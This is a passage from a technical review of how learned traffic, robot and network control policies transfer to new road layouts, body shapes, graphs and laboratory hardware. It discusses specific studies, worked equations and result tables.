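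The window's position largely rules out the explanation that the transferred policy succeeded by keeping cars off the simulated road. The window starts about 2.5 kilometres from the entrance, so cars that the policy holds back stay on the road and lower the average speed. Nearly all of the 2,200 cars an hour still entered, and both outflow and average speed rose.

The Flow benchmark reward raised outflow by 11 per cent over human traffic on the small merge, but it did not help on the I-696. A policy trained in the I-696 window with the same reward did no better than the transferred one, so the problem is probably the reward rather than the transfer. The retained share would also be misleading here, because both policies fall short of the baseline, by 9 and 14 vehicles an hour. Dividing one shortfall by the other gives a share of 65 per cent for a policy that makes traffic slightly worse.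 The formula is meaningful only if local training beats the baseline.

### Thirty policies for one merge

The I-696 test kept demand and the penetration rate constant. *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* (Zhang, Macke and colleagues, 2021) varied both. Its automated cars all run the same neural network, but each car uses only its own observations and the cars don't communicate. Besides the speeds and gaps, a car observes its distance to the next merge and the speed and position of the next car on the ramp.

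The team took this design from Cui and colleagues, who had tested it on the small merge. Without information about the junction and the traffic near it, the policy let 1,611 vehicles an hour through, only slightly more than with human drivers. With all the extra inputs they tried, it let through 1,791.

While a car is on the road, its reward at each step is

r = −η + (1 − η) × (average speed of all cars / top speed)

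and it receives a bonus when it leaves. The constant η, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the reward penalises the car's own time on the road. The penalty and the bonus matter because a car that earns reward only for the general speed earns more by staying. When Cui and colleagues removed both, an automated car stopped and let the ramp traffic pass at full speed. Outflow fell to 271 vehicles an hour, about a sixth of the human figure.

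Zhang and colleagues trained one policy for each combination of three highway inflows (1,650, 1,850 and 2,000 vehicles an hour), five penetration rates (10, 30, 50, 80 and 100 per cent) and two placements of the automated cars, either at random or with a fixed number of human drivers between them. Each of the 30 policies took about seven hours to train. The researchers then tested every policy at inflows from 1,600 to 2,000 and penetration rates up to 40 per cent, with both placements. They used the same 100 random seeds for every policy and for human traffic.

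The best policy was trained with random placement, an inflow of 2,000 vehicles an hour and 30 per cent automated cars. It improved significantly on human traffic at every tested share of automated cars from 1 per cent upwards. At 1 per cent and 2,000 vehicles an hour, only one automated car enters every three minutes. By contrast, under a policy trained at an inflow of 1,650, throughput and speed both fell as inflow rose.

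Placing the automated cars randomly in training worked better, even when the test spaced them evenly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to more varied training data, and a simple calculation supports their explanation. When 10 per cent of cars are automated and evenly spaced, nine human drivers always separate one automated car from the next. When 30 per cent are automated and randomly placed, about three in ten automated cars directly follow another automated car, while others follow long lines of human drivers. Random placement therefore trains the policy in arrangements that even spacing never produces, including the one in which the policy of Poudel and colleagues may have failed.

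The other two findings have similar explanations. According to Zhang and colleagues, a medium penetration rate supplies enough automated cars to learn from while leaving enough human drivers to cause congestion. A high inflow produces both dense and sparse traffic, whereas a low one mostly produces sparse traffic. They did not test these explanations separately. They also trained only one policy per combination, so a small difference between neighbouring settings could be due to chance. The advantage of random placement is the more reliable result because it appeared across several settings.

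Zhang and colleagues chose the best of the 30 policies using the same tests they used to measure its performance, so its results on the original merge are probably a little too favourable. They then tried it on the new road layouts, which they had not used to choose it.

### A second ramp and a second lane

The first new layout had a second ramp 200, 400, 600 or 800 metres after the first. With 1,800 cars an hour on the highway, the policy did better than human traffic at every distance, though its advantage was smallest at 200 metres.

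The pattern arises because a car approaching the first ramp observes only the next merge. If the second ramp is close, its congestion reaches back to the first, and the policy cannot detect the cause. When the ramps are 800 metres apart, the two merges hardly affect each other, and a car can deal with them one at a time, as in training. The observations limit the policy to a local problem, as the window did on I-696.

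The second layout added a lane on the left. The policy controlled 10 per cent of the cars in the right lane, and only human drivers used the left lane. Cars in the right lane yield to those from the ramp, so many drivers move left to go faster and cause new waves there. With the policy, traffic flowed significantly better than with human drivers alone at every right-lane inflow from 1,600 to 2,000. Zhang and colleagues found that smoother traffic in the right lane also meant fewer drivers changed lanes.

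They contrast this with earlier work by Cummins and colleagues, in which a wave-smoothing rule for a single-lane ring failed on a two-lane ring. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a ring has no ramp. At a merge, drivers change lanes largely to escape the queue behind the ramp, so a policy that shortens the queue removes that motive. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether any policy can reduce congestion from the left lane.

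The policy did no worse than human traffic on any test layout, so the study doesn't show where its advantage ends. The researchers also didn't train policies on the new layouts, so the size of the transfer gap is unknown. The 200-metre result suggests that the policy loses some performance when merges interact, and comparing it with a local policy that observes both ramps would show how much.

### When training traffic is too uniform

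How much variety a driving policy needs in training also depends on how it learns. *Behaviour cloning* trains a neural network to imitate recorded human driving by adjusting its weights to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. According to *Learning An Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control* (2023), the main weakness of this approach is that the network may fit the recordings closely but still drive badly when it controls the car and meets situations that the recordings lack.

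Very uniform recordings cause a more basic problem, because several driving rules can fit them equally well. The optimal velocity model, with its two response strengths α and β and its slope V′, shows how. Behind a leader at constant speed, its equations for small changes in the gap (x) and the driver's speed (u) reduce to

dx/dt = −u

du/dt = αV′x − (α + β)u

Recordings of such driving can reveal the product αV′ and the sum α + β, but not α, β and V′ separately. For example, suppose two hypothetical drivers keep the same gap at the leader's speed, one with α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and V′ = 0.5, and the other with α = 0.3, β = 0.7 and V′ = 1.0, all per second. The product is 0.3 and the sum is 1.0 for both, so they recover from any small disturbance in the same way.

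The two drivers behave differently once the leader's speed starts to oscillate. The first driver satisfies the string-stability condition, α + 2β ≥ 2V′ (1.4 against 1.0), but the second does not (1.7 against 2.0). If the oscillation has a period of about 31 seconds, a line of 20 drivers of the first kind reduces its amplitude to a third, while 20 of the second kind increase it by a fifth. A network that imitates only the steady recordings could learn either driver's rule.

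In *Implications of stop-and-go traffic on training learning-based car-following control*, Zhou, Peeta and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem in terms of *identifiability*, which means that the data single out one set of parameters. They showed that stop-and-go traffic in the recordings can make the parameters identifiable, and that it helps behaviour cloning perform better in other traffic conditions.

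They reached a different conclusion for reinforcement learning. Policies trained only behind leaders at constant speed could generalise to other traffic, although the same data would not have been enough to identify a driver's parameters. Numerical experiments agreed with the theory. The extra variation in stop-and-go traffic even made it harder for training to converge on the best policy.

The difference probably arises because a reinforcement-learning policy tries its own accelerations instead of copying a driver's. These vary the gap and the speed difference even behind a steady leader, and some responses earn more reward than others. The leaders presumably still have to drive at several different speeds. If every leader drove at 15 metres per second, the car's own speed would determine the speed difference exactly, and training could not separate the effects of these two inputs.

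The earlier *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) made the opposite choice. A learned policy drove the second car in a line of ten, behind a leader that produced stop-and-go traffic. The researchers used recorded traffic from a congested stretch of road and kept only trajectories with a top speed below 18 metres per second and a standard deviation of more than 2. They reasoned that free-flowing traffic reveals little about how well a car absorbs oscillations. This is a strong argument for testing on stop-and-go traffic, but the analysis of Zhou and colleagues suggests that training may not need it.

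This analysis is compatible with the advantage of high inflow in the 30-policy comparison because the tasks differ. Zhou and colleagues studied a car that follows a leader. The merge policies' reward includes the speed of every car on the road, so they can earn more by reducing congestion at the ramp. At an inflow of 1,650 there is little congestion to reduce, so the policies get few chances to learn how during training.

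### From an intersection to a highway merge

The policies for the two merges control only acceleration. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* tests a learned policy that also steers. Its controllers drive one car through an intersection without traffic lights, then must join a highway from an on-ramp without further training.

Two of the three controllers use *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans by calculating a short stretch of the future. At each step, the program uses a formula for the car's motion to predict where different sequences of acceleration and steering would take it. It searches for the sequence with the lowest cost, carries out only the first action, and starts again from the car's new position. In simplified form, the cost is

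J = Σ [q(distance from path)² + p(error in heading and speed)² + r(control effort)² + d(change in control)²]

The sum runs over the predicted steps, and the weights q, p, r and d set how much each term matters. The search also keeps acceleration and steering within limits. In this study, the program predicted 16 steps of 0.1 seconds each, which cover about 16 metres at 10 metres per second. A separate rule predicted the paths of other cars and, when a collision was close, replaced the target speed with steady braking to a stop.

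The first controller used MPC alone, with a fixed nominal speed. In the second, a neural network chose the target speed and MPC did the steering and accelerating. The third was a neural network that learned to do everything itself. The researchers trained the learned parts in heavy intersection traffic and ran each controller 1,000 times per traffic level:

| Controller | Intersection, hard: success (%) | Merge, easy and moderate: success (%) | Merge, hard: success (%) | Merge, hard: collisions (%) |
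|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC alone | 62.8 | 100 | 87.8 | 12.2 |
| MPC with learned target speed | 67.3 | 100 | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| Purely learned | 53.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The purely learned controller avoided collisions at the merge only because it left the road almost immediately. It had succeeded in more than half of the hard runs at the intersection, so its training score did not predict that it would fail completely at the merge.

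The other two controllers both had a success rate of 100 per cent, but the tests were easy, with one other car at the easy level and two at the moderate level. The results show that MPC did not need the learned part to handle the new road, but not which controller is better.

With four other cars, the learned part lowered the success rate at the hard merge by 4.5 percentage points, the same amount by which it had raised the rate at the hard intersection. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that it had learned to adjust the car's speed to traffic crossing from several directions, and that these adjustments disturbed MPC's timing when the car had to find a gap in a single stream. Whatever the cause, an engineer facing this merge would do better to remove the learned part than to transfer it.

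MPC also had an advantage that has little to do with robustness. It follows a reference path, which someone has to supply for the merge just as for the intersection, so the controller receives the new geometry as data. The network that chose the target speed received mainly the positions, speeds and headings of cars, along with a few figures such as the controlled car's progress along its path. If the purely learned controller also received mainly positions and headings, it had to store the shape of the intersection in its weights, and its inputs would not have shown where the new road ran. A fairer test of learned steering would give the controller the car's position and heading relative to its lane. The researchers say that a larger training budget or a better reward might have improved the purely learned controller.

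### Geometry, demand and control

The I-696 experiment is the cleanest test of a change in geometry, because demand, the penetration rate and the policy's controls all stayed the same. It shows that a policy can work on a much larger road when the part it controls resembles its training road. In the 30-policy comparison, the geometry stayed fixed, and the training traffic determined how well a policy performed at other levels of demand. The intersection experiment tested three controllers on the same new road in the same traffic. The difference between complete failure and success in every run with one or two other cars came from what the learned part controlled.

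The merge policies, which controlled only acceleration, transferred well, while the intersection policy, which also controlled steering, failed. Steering may not explain the whole difference, because the roads, rewards and traffic also differed. An experiment could isolate the effect of steering by training two policies on the small merge, one that controls only acceleration and one that also steers, and moving both to the same second road.

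Neither merge study varied the human drivers' driving style. Zhang and colleagues gave every simulated driver the same aggressiveness and list this as a limitation. The ring tests by Poudel and colleagues suggest that this limitation may be important.

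## Policies designed to accept a changed network or body

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, in a fixed order, so it cannot control a power grid that gains a line or a robot that gains a limb until someone redesigns it. Some of the merge policies avoided this problem because each car observed only itself and its surroundings. Designers can apply the same idea to other systems by building the policy from copies of one small network, one for each part. The copies either work independently or exchange messages with their neighbours.

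### When inputs and outputs no longer fit

Suppose a single-layer network sets a green time for each of three road junctions, based on the lengths of their queues. Every green time depends on all three queues, so the network has 3 × 3 = 9 weights. A fourth junction would require 4 × 4 = 16 weights, and the seven new ones would be untrained. A designer can reserve spare places for extra junctions and fill them with zeros, as Kreidieh, Wu and Bayen did on their ring, but the network can then grow only by the number of places reserved. If a place stays at zero throughout training, its weights stay at their arbitrary starting values.

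A change in the order of the junctions is harder to notice. If a technician swaps the cables of junctions 1 and 3, the neural network still runs, but it treats each junction's queue as the other's and sends the green times to the wrong junctions.

Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Grid*, tested changes of both kinds in a simulated maze. The agent moves by choosing from evenly spaced actuators. In the version they altered, the policy makes four choices at once, each from five options, giving 5⁴ = 625 possible actions.

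The paper compares three methods that turn the continuous output of a policy network into actuator numbers. Cacla, the simplest, rounds the output. Dynamic Neighborhood Construction (DNC) searches for better actions nearby, along one coordinate at a time. Distance-Guided Reinforcement Learning (DGRL), the paper's own method, samples nearby actions in all coordinates at once. DNC and DGRL both choose the final action with a *critic*, a second network that estimates how much reward an action will lead to.

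Hoppe and colleagues changed the maze after training and tested the policies without retraining them. The scores are medians over ten training runs, with 100 test episodes each. A score of −4.95 means the agent did not reach the goal within 100 steps.

| Change after training | DGRL, actuators in order | DNC, actuators in order | DGRL and DNC, actuators in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.58 | 9.57 | 9.50 |
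| Two more actuators | 8.28 | −4.45 | −4.95 |
| Four more actuators | −4.48 | −4.95 | −4.95 |
| Actuators shuffled | −4.95 | −4.95 | −4.95 |
| Policy outputs shuffled | 9.58 | 9.57 | 9.50 |
| More policy outputs | cannot run | cannot run | cannot run |

Cacla scored −4.95 even in the original maze, so its failures after the changes show nothing about transfer.

DGRL tolerated two extra actuators, but only when neighbouring numbers stood for neighbouring actuators. Hoppe and colleagues attribute this to the method's fixed representation of the actions. The tolerance may arise from their scaling step. The network outputs a position on a scale, which the program stretches to cover the available actuators. If five actuators, numbered 0 to 4, point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, an output in the middle of the scale selects actuator 2, at 144 degrees. With seven actuators, the same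 output selects actuator 3, at about 154 degrees, nearly the same direction. Across all outputs, the selected direction shifts by at most about 21 degrees with seven actuators and 32 degrees with nine. The critic would also have to score actuator numbers that were absent from its training.

When the actuators are in random order, the stretched scale can select one that points in a very different direction. Shuffling the actuators after training did the same damage. The agent still had all the actuators it needed to reach the goal, but the policy's numbers now referred to the wrong ones. Shuffling the policy's outputs did no harm, presumably because the four chosen actuators act together, regardless of which output chose each one.

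Without a policy trained on seven actuators to compare against, it is unclear how much of the drop from 9.58 to 8.28 is due to the transfer. The failures are easier to interpret, at least for the shuffled actuators, because shuffling did not make the task harder.

### One policy for every part

A *shared per-part policy* isn't tied to a fixed number of parts. The designer chooses a short list of readings that every part can supply. At each time step, the program runs the same neural network once per part, using that part's readings to produce its output. Training adjusts one set of weights using the experience of all the parts. Adding a part requires one more run per time step but no new weights, and the order of the parts doesn't matter because the network processes each one separately.

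The drawback is that each copy of the policy has information only about its own part. That information is enough only if the readings include whatever the parts need to coordinate.

Bouaouda, Boutayeb and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing deep reinforcement learning across cable-driven parallel robot configurations with actuator-level policies*, applied this design to robots that move a platform by winding and unwinding cables, each attached to a motor on a fixed frame. A conventional policy receives the platform's position, its distance from the target and the motor currents, and commands all the motors together. The shared policy controls one motor and receives the cable's length now and at the three previous steps, its desired length, and the motor's current.

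The motors are coordinated by their target cable lengths, which the program calculates from geometry. If a motor is at position A and the platform should be at p, the cable should have length |A − p|. For a target 3 metres across and 4 metres up, a motor at the origin needs a 5-metre cable, and an extra motor 10 metres along the floor would need one of about 8.06 metres. Because this calculation involves no learning, the network does not have to store the robot's shape in its weights. In the intersection experiment, model predictive control had a similar advantage because it received the new road as a reference path.

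The researchers trained the policy only in simulation, on a flat robot with four cables that moves in two dimensions. They repeated the training with four random seeds and kept the best policy from each run. On the training robot, the average position error over ten test episodes ranged from near zero to 0.25 metres, depending on speed, compared with up to 0.5 metres for the conventional policy. They then tested the shared policy, without further training, on three other robots:

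- On a simulated four-cable robot with a 5 by 5 metre workspace, it followed the target path, while the conventional policy failed.
- On a simulated robot with eight cables, its errors were similar to those on the original robot. The conventional policy cannot run there because the number of motors is different.
- On a physical robot with eight motors that moves in three dimensions, its error stayed below 0.04 metres on the path shown.

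The third transfer changes the number of motors, the geometry and the medium at once, so its success is strong evidence that the policy did not depend on the training robot's layout. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because the error depends on speed and Bouaouda and colleagues chose their best policy for the physical test.

The case for learning this controller is less clear. In the paper's summary table, a classical controller also handles a different mass, other layouts and any number of cables. The shared policy has an advantage only when the estimate of the platform's position is wrong. This advantage is plausible, because the policy never uses that estimate, but the table gives ticks and crosses instead of measured errors. It also gives the conventional policy a tick for new layouts, although according to the text this policy copes only with small differences.

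A fairer baseline appears in the paper's own appendix. To show that the chosen readings contain enough information, Bouaouda and colleagues write down a formula for the tension T of one cable:

T = F − m(L̈_d + k_v ė + k_p e)

F is the estimated pull of the platform on the cable, m is the estimated mass of the cable, L̈_d is the acceleration that the target length requires, and e is the error in length. Dots denote rates of change. If both estimates are exact, the error follows ë + k_v ė + k_p e = 0 and decays to zero for any positive k_v and k_p. Like the learned policy, this formula controls each motor separately, so it should transfer to other robots as easily as the policy does. Training the policy took between 16 and 85 hours per run, and a numerical comparison with the formula would show what that training adds.

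The tests cover only robots whose cables all meet at a single point. If a platform can tilt, the cables must control its orientation as well as its position. Bouaouda and colleagues describe their first results on such platforms as promising but unfinished.

### Messages between neighbours

Many systems have no simple formula that tells each part what to do. A *graph neural network* (GNN) lets the parts exchange information instead. It treats the system as a graph, with a node for each part and an edge for each connection. In one round of *message passing*, every node sends a message to its neighbours, adds up the messages it receives and combines the sum with its own value. With one number per node, a simple version is

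hᵢ′ = σ(b hᵢ + w Σ hⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the value at node i, and the sum covers its neighbours j. The weights b and w are the same at every node. The function σ makes the network nonlinear, for example by replacing negative values with zero, though this replacement has no effect in the example below. *Distributed Control of Network Systems* (Cao and Furieri, 2025) uses a layer of this form, with a list of numbers at each node and matrices as weights.

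Take three junctions in a line, A–B–C, with queues of 10, 0 and 5 cars, and let b = 0.6 and w = 0.2. After one round the values are

A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 6

B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × (10 + 5) = 3

C: 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 3

Now a fourth junction D, with a queue of 20, joins the line next to C. The weights stay the same. A and B have the same neighbours as before, so their new values are still 6 and 3. C has an additional neighbour and D is new:

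C: 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × (0 + 20) = 7

D: 0.6 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 13

Further rounds spread the information one edge at a time:

| Round | Three junctions: A, B, C | Four junctions: A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 0, 5 | 10, 0, 5, 20 |
| 1 | 6, 3, 3 | 6, 3, 7, 13 |
| 2 | 4.2, 3.6, 2.4 | 4.2, 4.4, 7.4, 9.2 |
| 3 | 3.24, 3.48, 2.16 | 3.40, 4.96, 7.16, 7.00 |

D's queue affects A only in the third round, and by just 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.16. After the last round, another small network, also the same at every node, turns each junction's value into a green time. (Most GNNs have separate weights for each round, but the nodes still share them.)

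A graph neural network (GNN) policy is *permutation equivariant*, which means that renumbering the junctions renumbers the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Swapping the numbers of junctions 1 and 3 therefore does not change the output for either junction, provided that the list of connections is correct.

A policy that can run on a new graph may still act badly there. If D joins at B instead of C, B has three neighbours, and its value after one round rises from 3 to 7. If no junction in training had three neighbours, the later layers may never have received a value that large. Averaging the messages instead of adding them keeps the values in a familiar range, but it gives B the same result for one neighbour with a queue of 10 as for three neighbours with queues of 10 each.

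### Robots with new bodies

A robot's body is also a graph, in which joints connect the limbs. In *RecMorph*, Rao, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise message passing for this use because each extra round mixes the limbs' values further. In the three-junction example, the difference between the largest and smallest values falls from 10 to about 1.3 after three rounds. If the same happens in a robot, a foot's values may become hard to tell from a hip's. The main alternative, attention, compares each limb with every limb, including itself, so 12 limbs require 144 comparisons and 30 require 900.

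RecMorph turns the body into a sequence. Starting from the torso, it follows each branch to its end before moving to the next. A simple two-legged robot becomes torso, left thigh, left shin, right thigh, right shin. A recurrent network then passes along the sequence in both directions. In the forward direction, it computes

hⱼ = tanh(A hⱼ₋₁ + B uⱼ + c)

where uⱼ describes limb j, hⱼ₋₁ carries information from the limbs before it, and A, B and c are learned weights that all the limbs share. An additional path preserves each limb's own information, and a shared final layer turns the result into joint commands. The work grows in proportion to the number of limbs.

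Rao and colleagues trained one policy for each of five tasks, including flat ground, slopes and obstacles, on 100 simulated bodies with up to 12 limbs. Training used about 100 million interactions and four random seeds. They compared RecMorph with other shared controllers, including some based on attention and some on graph messages. The best version of RecMorph had the highest average training score on every task, beating the best competitor by 4.9 per cent on flat ground and 48.1 per cent on slopes. These margins slightly overstate RecMorph's advantage because it had three versions and the best one differed between tasks.

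They then tested the policies, without further training, on changed dynamics, changed limb geometry and body graphs absent from training. They report that RecMorph kept its advantage over the other shared controllers in all three cases. This is direct evidence of topology transfer, which probably depends heavily on the training set, because its 100 bodies differ in how their parts connect. But all the compared policies were new to the test bodies, so the results do not show the size of the transfer gap, meaning how much better a policy trained on each new body would perform.

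Another test shows how easily a policy can come to depend on a labelling choice. The two-legged robot could equally well be torso, right thigh, right shin, left thigh, left shin. The body is the same, but information from the torso now reaches the right thigh after one step instead of three. Rao and colleagues tested 100 robots with 50 new orderings of this kind each:

| Order of limbs in training | Score, standard order | Score, new orders | Loss (%) |
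|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, first run | 1,095.0 | 399.3 | 63.5 |
| Standard, second run | 1,064.8 | 413.8 | 61.1 |
| Varied, first run | 1,369.3 | 1,268.1 | 7.4 |
| Varied, second run | 1,138.3 | 1,094.0 | 3.9 |

Policies trained with one order lost more than 60 per cent of their score when the order changed, although nothing physical was different. Varying the order between training episodes removed most of this loss without lowering the score in the standard order. There were only two runs of each kind, so the apparent gain in the standard order may be due to chance, but the difference in robustness is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. A GNN with ordinary message passing does not need this training because its output does not depend on the order.

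A policy may also ignore its designers' description of the body. When Rao and colleagues removed the limbs' relative positions and orientations from the inputs to MetaMorph, an attention-based controller, its scores did not fall systematically on any of the five tasks. The same change barely affected RecMorph on flat ground but lowered its scores more on the other tasks, most of all on slopes. Success on flat ground is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses the body's structure.

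Two of the study's other results concern bodies used in training, so they do not measure transfer to new ones. In one, the researchers trained policies on bodies with up to 30 limbs. RecMorph learned better than the attention-based controllers, but all scores were lower than on the smaller bodies because larger bodies are harder to control. Even for separate policies, each trained at length on a single body, the average score fell from 4,671 to 1,194.

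In the other, one policy learned to control four models of four-legged robot, each with 12 motorised joints. At normal friction, it fell in an average of 7.0 per cent of simulated trials, compared with 17.0 per cent for policies trained separately for each robot, though the rates varied widely between training runs. On slippery ground, the shared policy fell in 77.1 per cent of trials and the separate ones in 28.3 per cent, so training on several bodies gave no protection against low friction. Another shared policy completed 40 trials of 15 seconds on two of the physical robots without a fall, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent.

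### Routers, power lines and traffic lights

In a computer network, routers are the nodes and cables are the edges. With three rounds of message passing, a router learns about congestion up to three links away. If no two routers in the training network are further apart than that, the policy can learn to rely on each router having information about the whole network. In a larger network, with some routers ten links apart, the policy still runs without error, but a router may receive no information about congestion on most of a packet's route. Adding rounds is not an easy fix, because the later layers were trained only on values produced by three rounds. A transfer test should therefore vary the longest distance between routers as well as their number.

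A power grid is harder because losing a line changes the flow on the remaining lines as well as the graph. Suppose identical lines connect three stations A, B and C in a triangle, and A sends 90 megawatts to C. The route through B is twice as long as the direct line, so it carries 30 megawatts and the direct line carries 60. If the direct line fails, all 90 megawatts immediately flow through B, which overloads both remaining lines if each can carry only 80. A policy whose messages follow the power lines also loses the edge between A and C, so information from C takes two rounds to reach A instead of one, just when A has to reduce its output. Designers can avoid this delay by sending messages over a separate communication network.

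A grid with 20 lines has 20 possible single-line failures and 190 possible two-line failures, few enough for a tester to simulate them all and report the worst.

A traffic-signal policy with one output for each of the four phases at a crossroads cannot control a T-junction that has only three. One solution is to apply the same policy to each movement, such as "northbound, turning left", instead of to each junction as a whole. The neural network scores each movement, and the controller gives a green light to the compatible set of movements with the highest total score.

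A simple rule called *max-pressure* control already works this way. It scores each movement through an intersection as the number of cars queued to make it minus the number queued on the road it leads to. A movement with 12 cars waiting and 3 ahead scores 9, so it gets the green light over one with 8 waiting and 1 ahead, which scores 7. The rule needs no training and runs on any street plan with queue sensors. The traffic-light policy that researchers moved from Qinzhou to Lianyungang builds on max-pressure control, so part of any success there may come from the rule instead of the learning.

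A comparable baseline in routing is to send each packet along the shortest path, which a program can recalculate whenever a cable fails. Such rules adapt to a new network without retraining, so a test should report their scores next to the learned policy's at each network size. The policy may stop outperforming them well before it stops working.

### Stability on a changed graph

None of these designs guarantees that a changed graph will leave the system under control. Cao and Furieri prove such a guarantee for one family of GNN policies. Their definition of stability concerns totals over all future time. If the disturbances add up to a finite total, the actions and the system's deviations must do so too. (They measure totals with a general p-norm, of which a plain sum of absolute values is the simplest case.)

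The policy calculates each action in steps. A model of the system predicts the next state, and the policy treats any difference from the observed state as a disturbance w. One GNN passes the disturbances between neighbours, and a recurrent unit whose memory fades turns the result into a magnitude M. A second GNN looks at the states and produces a direction D between −1 and 1, with some randomness. The action is

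u = |M| × D

D is never larger than 1, so it cannot enlarge the action. The total action is therefore at most a fixed multiple of the total disturbance. Changing the communication graph or the weights changes this multiple but keeps it finite, so such changes cannot make a stable system unstable.

A system with one state shows why the guarantee says little about performance. Let the state follow

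xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + uₜ + wₜ₊₁

with a single disturbance that sets x to 1 at the start. Let the magnitude be 0.9 at the first step and zero afterwards. The outcome then depends on the direction:

| Direction D | States over time | Total deviation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1, 0, 0, … | 1 |
| 0 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, … | 10 |
| +1 | 1, 1.8, 1.62, … | 19 |

All three policies are stable, but the last performs nearly twice as badly as doing nothing. The proof covers every possible direction, so it holds before any training. Cao and Furieri confirm this in simulation, where their untrained policies brought groups of one to ten moving agents to rest.

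For the proof to hold, Cao and Furieri require a system that is already stable, or that a simple additional controller has made stable. If the factor in the example were 1.1 instead of 0.9, the deviation would grow by itself, and a policy of this family with D = 0 would not stop it. In the simulations, the additional controller pulls each agent towards its goal with a force proportional to the distance.

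They trained policies to steer five agents to their goals without collisions, using five random seeds, and tested them with five, seven and ten agents over 100 random starts. Each agent exchanged messages with others within a certain radius, so the graph changed as they moved. The published rewards are sums over the agents and therefore rise with their number. Dividing by the number of agents gives a fairer comparison:

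| Policy | Reward per agent, 5 agents | 7 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 54.8 | 53.0 | 50.3 |
| Without the stability guarantee | 40.7 | 38.2 | 35.2 |
| Central policy network instead of a GNN | 33.7 | cannot run | cannot run |
| Central critic instead of a GNN critic | 30.0 | 27.3 | 24.6 |

The full design's reward per agent fell by about 8 per cent between five and ten agents, and that of the version without the guarantee fell by about 14 per cent. Some of the loss may come from the greater risk of collisions in a larger group, which a policy trained with ten agents would also face. The version without the guarantee may have done worse because it also lacked the controller that pulls agents to their goals. Testing that controller alone would show how much of the reward comes from learning.

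The proof distinguishes the *coupling graph*, which shows which parts physically affect each other, from the *communication graph*, which shows which parts exchange messages. Only the communication graph can change freely, so the guarantee covers a failed radio link. A failed power line changes the system itself. The guarantee then applies only if the altered grid is still stable under its simple controller, and the policy needs a new model to calculate the disturbances. Adding an agent also creates a new system, so someone has to check the same stability assumption for it.

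Cao and Furieri also derive a limit on how far the system's path can shift when the communication graph changes. One part of the limit grows with the size of the change, but another part remains even when the graph stays the same, because the direction is random. They acknowledge that this makes the limit loose. It cannot show that a small change in the graph has only a small effect.

This definition of stability is too weak for traffic. It assumes that disturbances eventually fade, and it does not require string stability, because the total can stay finite while a disturbance grows along a line of cars.

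## From simulation to laboratory hardware

A policy may perform worse in the laboratory than in simulation, even on a model of the same streets, because real motors respond late, wheels slip and sensors make errors. Researchers have four main ways of preparing a policy for these differences, but small-scale traffic experiments show that their results can vary.

### What hardware adds

Delay alone can make a good controller unstable. Suppose a car's speed differs from its target by e, and the controller asks for an acceleration of −ke. In a simulator where the car responds at once,

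de/dt = −k e(t)

The error dies away for any positive k, and a larger k removes it faster, so training favours a large k. If the car responds τ seconds late, the equation becomes

de/dt = −k e(t − τ)

and the error dies away only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. With k = 4 per second and a delay of half a second, kτ is 2. The speed then swings further from its target each time, until it reaches the limits of the car. The simulator, which has no delay, gives this controller an excellent score.

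Da and colleagues sort the differences between simulation and reality by the part of the Markov decision process they affect. Observations differ because real sensors give noisy, incomplete readings. Actions differ because real machinery takes time to respond, while most simulators model the response as instant. Differences in friction and mass change the transitions, and a reward designed in a simulator may not account for cases that occur outside it. *Physical AI* adds starting conditions and tasks that training never covered, and warns that each kind of difference needs its own remedy.

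Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, measured the effect in stages. Their laboratory has 1:18-scale cars, an overhead camera, and a map with an intersection, a highway loop and ramps. They trained three policies on the intersection alone, in a simulator with perfect sensors and instant responses. They then ran each policy on the whole map in three places: that simulator, the laboratory, and a "digital twin", a more realistic simulation fitted to recordings of the real cars. In each place, three cars drove for 18 seconds in each of 27 runs:

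| Environment | Collisions between cars per 100 m | Distance outside the lane (m per 100 m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 0.37 | 46.0 | 0.759 |
| Digital twin | 2.10 | 38.8 | 0.771 |
| Laboratory | 4.49 | 41.1 | 0.728 |

At these speeds, the rates correspond to roughly 4, 24 and 48 collisions in total. The increase from the simulator to the twin could come from the twin's greater realism, its added layer of control, or both. In the simulator, the policy drives the cars directly, whereas in the twin and the laboratory, model predictive control follows the path that the policy proposes. Beerwerth and colleagues credit this layer with the better lane keeping.

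The twin and the laboratory both have the extra layer, so comparing them isolates the effect of hardware better. The collision rate doubled from the twin to the laboratory, but it varied so much from run to run that the difference is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

The policies were also weak before they reached the hardware, since the cars drove over a third of their distance at least partly outside their lanes in all three places. In early laboratory runs with five cars, the cars collided so often that the researchers reduced the number to three. The published figures are therefore for an easier task than the one they first tried.

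A small car also does not behave exactly like a large one. Beerwerth and colleagues point out that inertia, friction and delay do not shrink in proportion to a car's length. A scaled test can therefore show that a policy works on real hardware, but not how it would handle a full-sized car.

### Four responses and their assumptions

Let ξ be the simulator settings that may be wrong, such as delay, mass or friction, and let J(π, ξ) be the score of policy π under those settings.

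*System identification* measures the hardware and then chooses the settings that best reproduce the measurements:

minimise over ξ: Σ (measured next state − simulated next state)²

The policy then trains with those settings. In the delay example, an engineer measures a delay of 0.5 seconds and adds it to the simulator, and the policy learns to keep k below about 3.1. This works if the simulator has a setting for everything that matters and the hardware does not change after the measurement.

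*Domain randomisation* draws the settings from a range p during training and maximises the average score:

maximise over π: E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

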